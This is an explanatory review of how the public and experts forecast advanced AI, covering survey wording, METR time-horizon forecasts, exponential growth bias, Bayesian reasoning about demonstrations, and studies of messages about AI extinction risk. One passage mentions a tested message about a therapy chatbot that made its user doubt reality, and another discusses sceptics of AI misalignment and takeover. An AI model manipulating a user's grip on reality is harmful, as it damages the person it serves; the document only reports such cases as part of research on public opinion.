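The researchers and the public gave very similar dates for when AI systems will have subjective experience, although the public was more inclined to think this would never happen. Both groups could be wrong, since nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system has subjective experience. The samples also have weaknesses, as only 6% of the invited researchers took part and the public sample came from Prolific, whose members differed from a nationally representative sample on 82% of the AIMS questions.

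When participants guessed each group's median answer, both the public and the researchers tended to guess too early, except that each group estimated its own dates accurately when the question asked for a year. The public therefore tended to think that researchers expected AI with subjective experience sooner than the researchers actually did, and researchers made the same mistake about the public. One possible reason is that bold predictions get more attention than cautious ones. A striking product could then change people's predictions without making anything easier to picture, if they assumed it had impressed everyone else, including the experts, and adjusted their own answers to match.

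### How the question moves the answer

The two question formats in the table above produced different forecasts. Members of the public who gave probabilities thought there was a 60% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2100, while those who gave years thought the chance would reach 90% by 2075. People who gave years could not answer "never", so even firm sceptics had to name a year. The formats differed mainly at high probabilities. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a complete forecast to each person's answers, the dates at which the chance reached 50% did not differ significantly between the two formats.

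Answers also depend on what a question emphasizes. The researchers' median probability for 2100 was 70% for AI with subjective experience, but 40% among those asked specifically about AI that could suffer, even though the definition of subjective experience already mentioned pain.

Experts can give forecasts that are decades apart when they are asked about jobs instead of tasks. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. The researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047, and the same chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be much closer. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, interpret the later date as including the time businesses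 need to put the technology to use. They add that wording can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

The Swedish question was about jobs, which Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect made their respondents more sceptical. How researchers report the answers can matter as much. Of the Swedes who answered, 72% said that AI would never do every job as well as humans. If researchers exclude this group, as the AIMS survey does with people who say never, the median answer is 11 to 15 years away. Someone could therefore use the same survey to report that the Swedish public expects human-level AI before 2040, or that it doesn't expect it at all.

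These differences make it risky to say whether the public expects advanced AI earlier or later than experts do. According to Pauketat and colleagues, the American public expects general intelligence and superintelligence within two to five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100. But the experts were judging a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. Someone who takes "general intelligence" to mean a chatbot that can discuss any subject could name a date decades earlier while agreeing entirely with the experts about the technology.

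### Forecasts that can be checked

Nobody will know for years whether most of these dates are right, but the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a measure that changes within months, METR's time horizon at 80% reliability. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI model completes successfully 80% of the time. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and members of the public. The public group consists largely of especially engaged participants in earlier research, weighted to resemble the US population.

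| | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Year by which an eight-hour horizon is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Respondents were forecasting the longest horizon achieved by the end of the year, so the public's median was already too low with more than seven months to go. The experts' and superforecasters' medians were less than half an hour above the Mythos model's horizon.

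On this measure, the public expected slower progress than occurred. A single result about software tasks is a narrow test, and a person could underestimate progress on those tasks and still expect AGI far too soon. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that impressive products had given the public an inflated view of AI progress in general. The three groups differ much more in their forecasts for eight-hour tasks than in those for the end of the year. For eight-hour tasks, the public's median is seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'.

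### Exponential growth bias

People tend to underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias. In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers that grew at a constant rate, and the answers were far too low. Stango and Zinman later found the same bias in how households think about compound interest. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans thought of the spread of the coronavirus as a steady increase when it was accelerating.

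A small error about the shape of AI's growth curve can shift a predicted date by decades. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. After six months it can do two-hour tasks. Someone who expects it to gain another hour every six months will predict 11-hour tasks after five years, while doubling gives 1,024 hours. The system would manage a month's work, or 160 hours, in less than four years with doubling, but would take almost 80 years with steady addition.

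Exponential growth bias therefore leads people to expect advanced AI later, while vividness is supposed to lead them to expect it sooner. A product could have both effects by making AI easier to picture and adding another point to a growth curve that people misread. Even if both effects were large, they could cancel out, and a survey would find no change in the average expected date.

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the bias could explain. The public expected the time horizon to double from 1.5 to 3 hours in a little over eight months. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would reach eight hours around the end of 2027. If it instead gained 1.5 hours every eight months or so, it would reach eight hours in spring 2029. The next table repeats the calculation for each group.

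| | Eight hours if doubling continues | Eight hours if the same number of hours is added | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Public | 2027 | 2029 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' answer is about what steady addition would give, but they may have reached it by expecting the doubling to slow down. The public's answer is eight years later than steady addition from its own short-term forecast, so exponential growth bias cannot be the whole explanation. Some people may have expected progress to stall. Others may have answered the two questions separately, without noticing that one answer limited the other. The medians may also come from different people, and a large minority who thought the eight-hour mark was decades away would move the group's median a long way.

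People can reasonably expect AI progress to fall short of continued doubling. Coronavirus infections slowed when people stayed at home, and AI progress could slow if companies ran short of money, electricity or computer chips. Exponential growth bias means misjudging what a given growth rate implies, so a person who works out the implication correctly but doubts that the rate will last is not showing this bias.

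### Whether people were responding to real news

Even if people moved their expected dates for advanced AI closer after ChatGPT's release, they may have had good reason. Someone who learned in 2022 that a computer could write a passable essay had new evidence about the state of AI.

Experts also moved their forecasts earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at all tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the date for the automation of all occupations 48 years earlier. Prediction markets and models based on computing power shifted in the same direction. The public's three-year shift on sentience is small by comparison, though it concerns a different question. Agreement with experts is some evidence that the public's shift was reasonable, but the evidence is weaker because the experts had seen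 the same products and may have been impressed by them too.

Vivid AI products do not explain more recent changes in expectations well. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate how important AI would be by 2040, on a 10-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The average rating rose by 0.39 points among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public. If vivid products were the main cause, one might expect the largest rise among the public, who follow AI least closely and are most easily surprised by it. But the public may not have seen the new products, and the scale measures how important AI will be by a fixed date, not when a particular kind of AI will arrive.

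None of these surveys can separate the effect of a vivid experience from reasonable updating on new information, because ChatGPT provided the experience and the information at once. Comparisons of officials' views before and after its release have the same problem. An experiment could separate the two effects by randomly assigning people to four groups. One group would watch a video of an AI system doing something they did not know AI could do, and another would read a plain description of the same thing. The other two groups would do the same with something they already knew AI could do. Everyone would then estimate when several kinds of advanced AI will arrive, with "never" as an option.

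If people respond only to information, the two groups that learned something new should change their predicted dates equally, and the other two should not change theirs at all. If vividness has an effect of its own, people who watched a video should give earlier dates than people who read the matching description, even when they already knew about the ability. The video and the text would have to contain the same facts, including how often the system fails, because a viewer who sees one smooth success may conclude that the system always works. If vividness affects dates as little as it affects attitudes in the meta-analysis by Blondé and Girandola once outliers are removed, the experiment would need about 1,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

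## What a demonstration and a projection can each establish

Demonstrations and projections can both change what people expect of AI, but they support different conclusions. A demonstration shows what a system can do now, either live or in a recording. A projection is a claim about what future systems will do. It can come from extending a chart of AI progress past the present, or from an expert survey, an argument or a story.

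Demonstrations are often more vivid than projections, but either can be vivid or dull.

| | Vivid | Dull |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A film of an AI agent building and testing an app | GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Projection | *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that narrates the arrival of superhuman AI | A line through METR's time horizons, extended to 2030 |

The benchmark score is a demonstration because someone ran the system on real tasks, even though most readers see only the number. The scenario is a projection, however lifelike its details. An animation of a robot cooking dinner in 2035 is also a projection, even though the viewer sees a robot at work.

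If a film persuades people more than a trend line does, that could be because it is vivid or because it shows something real. Comparing the film with the scenario, or the score with the trend line, would come closer to isolating the effect of showing something real.

Presenters also mix demonstrations with projections. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a 1958 newspaper report on the US Navy's demonstration of the perceptron, a simple forerunner of today's neural networks. The report called it the "embryo" of a computer that the Navy expected to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. The audience saw what the machine did that day but had to take the predicted abilities on trust.

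### What one success proves

A demonstration can refute the claim that something is impossible. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one shot in May 2026. Anyone who had said that no such model could do this was wrong. But the success doesn't show how many other open problems the model could solve, which ones are beyond it, or when a better model will arrive.

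A benchmark score gives a success rate over many tasks, but that rate applies only to tasks like those on the test. Mitchell warns that benchmark names make this easy to forget. When machines outscored people on tests of "reading comprehension", news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The tests covered only a narrow part of that skill, and machines could answer many of them using statistical shortcuts.

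Viewers can also misjudge how remarkable a real success is. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Dreyfus (1965) describes a reviewer who praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years. The program did produce the proof, but Dreyfus traced it back to Pappus, in about AD 300, and the theorem was an elementary one about triangles with two equal sides.

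The conditions of a demonstration also affect what it can establish. Dreyfus notes that an early chess program beat a beginner, but on a six-by-six board. Another program solved difficult chess endings, but only those in which it kept the opponent in check, which left far fewer moves to consider. A viewer who didn't know about these restrictions would have overestimated both programs.

### How much one success should change a belief

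How much evidence a success provides depends on who chose the task. In an invented example, Gina thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is reliable at planning trips. Its maker shows her a trip the system planned well. She thinks the maker had a 95% chance of producing such a success if the system is reliable, and a 60% chance if it is not.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, divides the chance that the system is reliable and succeeds by the total chance of a success:

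(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.19 / 0.67 ≈ 28%

Gina should therefore become only slightly more confident. Now suppose that she chooses the trip herself, with an awkward connection and a fussy traveller. She gives a reliable system a 70% chance of planning it well and an unreliable one a 10% chance. If it succeeds, the result is much stronger evidence:

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 64%

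The same rule shows what she should believe after a failure.

| | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The maker chooses the task | 28% | 3% |
| Gina chooses the task | 64% | 8% |

A failure on the maker's own task is the more damaging one, because the maker had every chance to pick something easy.

Retakes alone could give an unreliable system a 60% chance of producing a successful demonstration. A system that succeeds one time in ten has about a 61% chance of at least one success in nine takes, and the maker can choose to show Gina only a successful take.

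If each success were independent evidence, Gina would need to see four successes chosen by the maker for her confidence to reach 61%, still slightly lower than it would be after one success on her own task. But a maker that can select one good result can select four, so the extra films add less than this calculation implies.

### What a projection rests on

Projections include the rates and dates that demonstrations leave out. In 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. A year later, he and two colleagues wrote that existing programs needed "only moderate extrapolation" to prove an important theorem and compose music of aesthetic value. Dreyfus quotes both statements. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the first prediction.

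Simon's listeners could observe what the programs did, but they had to trust his model of how AI would improve to accept that a moderate extrapolation was enough. Forecasts based on trend lines require the same kind of trust. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person three hours. One analyst expects that length to double every four months and another every seven, because they started their charts in different years. The first therefore expects it to reach a month's work, or 160 hours, in just under two years, and the second in more than three. A third analyst, who expects progress to stall, might accept every past measurement and give no date.

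People who make projections can earn some trust by also predicting things that others can soon check. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) recalls a conference panel where most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two tentatively answered. They named a robot putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, researchers made an unexpected breakthrough on that test, though the score was still below 80%.

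Yudkowsky concluded that the panel had no real model of progress behind its long forecasts. The panel's silence is weak evidence for this, because careful people may hesitate to name an exact limit in front of an audience. His question is still a useful test, and it applies equally to people who say AGI is near. They should be able to name something modest that AI will do soon and others doubt.

### Viewers who say they expected it

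Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in December 2024 that some people can watch any demonstration meant to warn them that advanced AI could cause human extinction and find no reason to change their minds. A knowledgeable optimist can examine the system's code and training data and reply that its behavior was obvious. Software only follows its instructions, so someone who reasons well enough about it will never be surprised. Others may feel afterwards that they could have predicted the result, even if they could not.

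Bayes' rule supports the optimist who really expected the behaviour. If Gina thought a success was 95% likely whether or not the system was reliable, seeing one would leave her estimate at 20%. It is hard to tell real foresight from hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one knew it would happen. Asking viewers to write down a prediction before the demonstration would help. Byrnes suggested another remedy, quoting real people who have made the claim that the demonstration disproves.

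One reader replied that the demonstrations that fail to persuade people may be weak. The reader imagined a visitor to the past explaining the chemistry and design of a gun to someone who understands both but laughs at the idea that such a small object could hurt anyone from a distance. The visitor then shoots an apple out of the doubter's hand. The shot persuades because it shows exactly what the doubter thought impossible, so the analogy supports demonstrations that address a specific doubt more than demonstrations in general.

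Another reader divided the sceptics into three groups:

- Capability sceptics think that AGI is very far off. An impressive system can change their minds, and the reader believed that ChatGPT had done this for many people.
- Misalignment sceptics think that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realize it should be kind. A system that behaves badly may persuade some of them, but others will reply that it wasn't intelligent enough.
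- Takeover sceptics think that people would keep control even of a hostile machine. The reader saw no way to demonstrate a takeover to them.

Byrnes agreed that some demonstrations would persuade some people, but answered that many doubts are about people and institutions. Someone may believe that nobody would be stupid enough to run an AI that could kill many people, or that managers or governments would stop anyone who tried. Refuting this belief would require evidence of how companies and governments behave, which a demonstration of software cannot provide.

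An optimist in the same discussion agreed that Byrnes's description of his position was a fair caricature. He put the chance that a system trained to predict text would turn into a single-minded pursuer of some goal at basically zero, so he said that seeing this happen naturally would change his mind. He would not be moved by experiments in which researchers gave an AI a goal and it pursued that goal. His answer suggests that researchers designing a demonstration could first ask sceptics what they are confident will not happen.

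Participants in the discussion also disagreed about whether people should act on a projection when nobody can demonstrate the danger. One reader feared that rewarding such warnings would encourage people to invent risks, since false warnings would bring as much influence as true ones. Byrnes replied that a sound argument can rest on indirect evidence, and that Alan Turing and John von Neumann had worried about advanced AI without a demonstration. The reader's concern is a good reason to examine the steps of an argument closely, but ignoring every danger until someone can demonstrate it would fail whenever the first clear demonstration is the disaster itself.

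### From the first step to the last

People can also conclude too much from a demonstration. Mitchell writes that when a machine does something amazing in a narrow area, people often assume the whole field has moved that much closer to general AI. Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

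Machine translation was an early example. In the 1950s, researchers quickly built programs that replaced words with their equivalents in another language. Bar-Hillel reported that many of them thought a working system was close because they had solved so many problems so fast, but those problems were the easiest ones. Suppose a project consists of 90 problems that take a day each and 10 that take 100 days each. Solving the first 90% of the problems would be only 8% of the work (90 days out of 1,090). By 1965, according to Dreyfus, five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years without achieving high-quality translation.

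Yudkowsky adds that the first impressive tasks machines accomplish will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Deep Blue won at chess without the something-like-general intelligence that some people had thought a computer would need. Its techniques did not carry over easily to other tasks, so its victory taught people more about chess than about progress towards AGI. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, more seriously because its methods were more general. Viewers who see only the winning move cannot tell how general the methods behind it are.

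Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, thought that Dreyfus was making the opposite error. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) asked how Dreyfus had measured progress before declaring that the field had stagnated. He wrote that even if a task was beyond the computers of the time, one could still ask whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. He added that a machine had beaten Dreyfus at chess while one of Dreyfus's papers was in press.

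Simon and Dreyfus were both wrong about chess. Simon's predicted date was off by thirty years, and Dreyfus, who according to Papert held that machines could play checkers but not chess, was wrong about the limit. The early programs played poorly. They showed that a computer could play some chess, but not how soon one would play well or whether one ever would.

Bergstrom and West, in *The First-Step Fallacy*, apply the idea to language models. They mock the promise that the models cannot do mathematics yet but will only get better, and they criticize promises to fix invented facts in the same way. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who forecast that AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The promise about mathematics has held up better than their tone suggested, as OpenAI's solution to the open problem shows. It has also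 held up better than the promise about facts, since incorrect information was still a common failure in LifeVal's comparison of models up to GPT-6 Astra.

Bergstrom and West's version of the fallacy is also broader than Dreyfus's. Dreyfus objected to treating any improvement as progress along a path to AGI, while Bergstrom and West object to the belief that fast recent progress makes further progress inevitable. "Inevitable" is too strong, but a series of improvements on the same test is better evidence about the next result than a single success. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because nobody knows whether there is one path to AGI or how far along it the test reaches.

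### Whether any event could settle the matter

Yudkowsky argues that people who wait for a demonstration so impressive that everyone agrees AGI is close will not see one before AGI itself arrives. He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted or reported the smoke, even when they began to cough. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. People apparently tried to look calm while checking how others were reacting, and each person's calm reassured the rest.

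Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish. He expects the signs of AGI to be like the smoke, which people can always explain away.

Yudkowsky supports this with cases in which even the inventors could not tell how close they were. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky picked these cases because the forecasts were wrong, so they show that experts can miss a nearby breakthrough, but they don't show how often this happens. He acknowledges that other people said "fifty years" and were right.

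AI milestones have also failed to produce agreement. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists playing chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars as feats that people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI systems have since achieved them, but most people did not conclude that AGI was about to arrive. Gina's example suggests why a public event may not settle an argument. If she and a friend both start with an estimate of 20%, but she thinks the task was a fair test and he thinks the maker chose an easy one, the same success raises her estimate to 64% and his to 28%.

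Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that people need such an alarm or that real fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. Grace also collected social media posts about alarms that everyone ignored. These examples show that an alarm can fail to make a group leave, but not how often this happens, since people rarely post about leaving a building without incident.

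Her larger objection, which does not depend on fire alarms, is that fear of embarrassment slows people down without paralysing them. Evidence accumulates, discussion spreads, and a few people speak up early, making it less awkward for others to follow. She writes that if most people believed the world was flat, they could become much more accurate this way without a single event that convinced everybody at once.

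A critic of Grace's essay replied that people rarely coordinate well before a danger arrives unless something creates common knowledge, and cited the response to Covid-19. Gradual persuasion may be too slow if AI advances quickly, but that is a different objection from the claim that demonstrations change nothing until everyone agrees. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated AI as slightly more important in 2026 than in 2025, which fits Grace's picture of gradual change, although Yudkowsky is more concerned with whether people act than with what they tell a survey.

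## How demonstrations and projections change opinion

People can learn something from a demonstration without changing their minds about anything else. Suppose Helen hears a program imitate her voice from a short recording. She now knows that software can do this, but she may not expect advanced AI any sooner, worry more about fraud or want a new law. Studies of opinion therefore need to measure four outcomes separately: beliefs about what AI can do, beliefs about when it will do more, worry, and support for policies. Several studies instead measure people's estimates of the probability of a disaster, which combine the first two with a guess about how well people will respond.

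### Forecasts with different dates

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people react more strongly to a forecast of AI replacing workers when the forecast date is nearer. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group received no date.

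According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), people who read a forecast with an earlier date were generally no more concerned about losing jobs to AI than people who read one with a later date. They were also no more likely to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of these policies.

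UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) also reports that the forecasts moved participants' own estimates of when jobs would disappear only slightly earlier, if at all. Many participants may not have believed the date they read. If someone reads "2026" and still expects to keep her job until 2045, her answers don't show how she would react if she expected to lose it soon. Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found the forecasts.

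A small effect also remains possible. If the four groups were equal in size, a comparison between two of them had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. In the meta-analysis described earlier, vividness had an average effect on attitudes of 0.17 without outliers, so the comparison could have missed an effect of that size.

#### Making a risk feel close

A date may be too abstract to make a risk feel close. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried a more personal method with two risks unrelated to AI. Participants answered questions about their lives, then spent about six minutes writing a story about themselves, with a language model suggesting how to continue. The 1,007 people in the first experiment imagined waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. The 894 people in the second imagined a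 cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives.

Ashkinaze and colleagues compared these participants with people who read an expert-written story on the same issue, and with people who used the same tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the differences between groups, measured in standard deviations.

| | Compared with reading a story | Compared with unrelated writing |
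|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the risk felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: support for the policy | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Satellite security: how close the risk felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security: support for the policy | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The personal stories made both risks feel closer by similar amounts, but they clearly increased support only for satellite security. The effect of 0.10 on support for science funding was not statistically significant. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect on support for satellite security because the issue is less partisan. They also changed the questions between the experiments, from two items about policy to seven sliders that left more room for answers to rise, so the effects on support for the two policies may differ less than they appear to in the table.

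People who knew little about science funding became 0.32 standard deviations more supportive than those who read the expert's story, while people who knew more barely changed. A similar exercise about AI might therefore have more effect on people who have not formed an opinion about it.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans messages that presented AI's environmental effects as good or bad. Positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. By contrast, Menon and Zhang's participants did not change their views on policy, possibly because people's views on regulation depend more on whether they think AI is harmful than on when they expect it. But those participants had also read about a serious harm,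 the loss of jobs.

### Using a chatbot

Trying a chatbot is also a demonstration, but it isn't designed to frighten people. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) tested this kind of demonstration in a randomized experiment. In July 2023, they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT for three work tasks and told the other 537 to do the tasks without it. The tasks were to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge two opposing texts and answer questions about a complicated text.

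Haslberger and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT were no more afraid that technology, or someone better at using it, would replace them at work. They were more likely to think AI would benefit them and society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid of losing their jobs and more negative about AI.

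The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) reports that half an hour with ChatGPT made people more supportive of job guarantees and retraining programmes, but less supportive of restrictions on AI. "Support for policy" is therefore clearly too broad as a single outcome. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who expected to gain from AI also realized that others might lose from it. They did not register this explanation before the experiment, so it needs a separate test.

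Earlier experiments that gave people information about automation also had different results for different policies. Haslberger and colleagues describe one by Gallego and others in which the information increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers. In a series of studies by Zhang, such information changed people's factual beliefs about automation but not their policy preferences.

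The ChatGPT experiment provides little evidence about people who avoid AI, since all participants had accounts. The tasks also suited a chatbot, and a person who got help with a difficult email had good reason to like it. People who watched an AI agent do their whole job might have reacted differently. The experiment did not test whether the warmer views were more accurate.

### Arguments that AI could destroy humanity

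AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal surveys of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. One argument, used as a control, was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

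In the first survey, which gave counterarguments with each argument, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. If people were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. In the main survey, which had 500 people and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The average increase was about 1.3 percentage points.

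The counterarguments probably explain why the direction changed, but AI Impacts compared separate rounds of the survey and did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments. The answer format also affected the results. People who chose from buttons marked with ranges gave much lower initial estimates than others, perhaps because the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. People who used a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, perhaps because they could not find the same spot again.

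The argument from expert opinion raised estimates the least, although people who warn about AI often rely on it. One reader of the results pointed out that the argument included 5% as an example of an expert's estimate. Participants' initial estimates averaged 24%, so some participants may have lowered theirs to be closer to the experts'.

#### Before and after, without a control group

Other studies report larger changes but had no comparison group. The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, ran ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch residents each. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century, then read an article or watched a video about this danger and answered again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

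Participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find, so some may have raised their answers to the second question because they thought they were expected to. A control group that watched an unrelated video would have helped measure this. Videos had a larger effect than articles, but they also had different speakers and content, so vividness may not be the reason.

The Existential Risk Observatory also reports that awareness increased in 40% of participants on average, meaning they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction. It treated a lower ranking as no effect. If half the participants had changed their ranking at random, about a quarter of all participants would have counted as more aware, even though the average ranking had not changed.

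#### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report the answers of the 89 people whose surveys from before and after the event they could match.

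Attendees chose a range for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, while the average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median makes the change look larger than it was because it can jump a whole range when only a few people change their answers.

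| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, as in the science funding experiment. But attendees rated their earlier familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just changed their mind might decide that they had known little before, which would produce part of this pattern. Only two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, so the apparent fall in that group is very weak evidence.

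The attendees' views were also unusual before Soares spoke. Their average estimate was about 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and an average of 16%. In the Harvard audience, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards.

The study had no control group, and Soares, one of its authors, was also the speaker. Some attendees may have raised their answers to please him, although the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and that the audience was self-selected. Even if the whole change was sincere and the event did persuade people, their new estimates were not necessarily closer to the truth.

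### Messages that people find compelling

People can find a message compelling without changing their minds. In the main AI Impacts survey, the argument about music was among the three most compelling and among the three worst at raising people's estimates. This makes it risky to judge messages by asking people which ones they find compelling.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI risk, three on each of six themes. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions each, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about human extinction scored lowest.

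Extinction ranked last or second to last among the six themes for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth. But the method measures only relative appeal. An extinction message could persuade many people even if it came last in every comparison, and a jobs message could come first because most people already agree with it.

Each theme had only three messages, so a single message can also change a ranking. The mental health theme's average score was lowered by one message about a chatbot that had been a good therapist until it made its user doubt reality. The theme's other two messages averaged about zero, meaning that people chose them as best and as worst about equally often.

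Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition, but their message test did not record whether anyone acted. Their focus groups give reason to doubt that jobs, the theme that did best in the test, would have this effect. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected a threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain.

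The authors favour mobilizing the public to demand stronger AI policy, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes. They also believe the risk of extinction is real, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced. The test did not distinguish these explanations from simpler ones, such as people thinking extinction is unlikely.

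Political groups also test messages about AI. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticizes a Blue Rose Research survey for being presented as a neutral picture of opinion when its last slide identifies the rhetoric that most "increases support for Democrats". ITIF is a think tank with its own views on technology policy. The survey's figures may still be accurate, but a message that wins votes may not change what people believe about AI.

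### Demonstrations for policymakers

Advocates and technologists have also demonstrated AI to policymakers. CivAI, a non-profit founded by two software engineers, shows lawmakers and officials how people could use AI for fraud and disinformation. Its demonstrations use fake emails, images and news stories about members of the audience. Audiences have included staff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and a group of lawmakers from several states. The founders told Pluribus News that they do not promote particular policies (*AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*).

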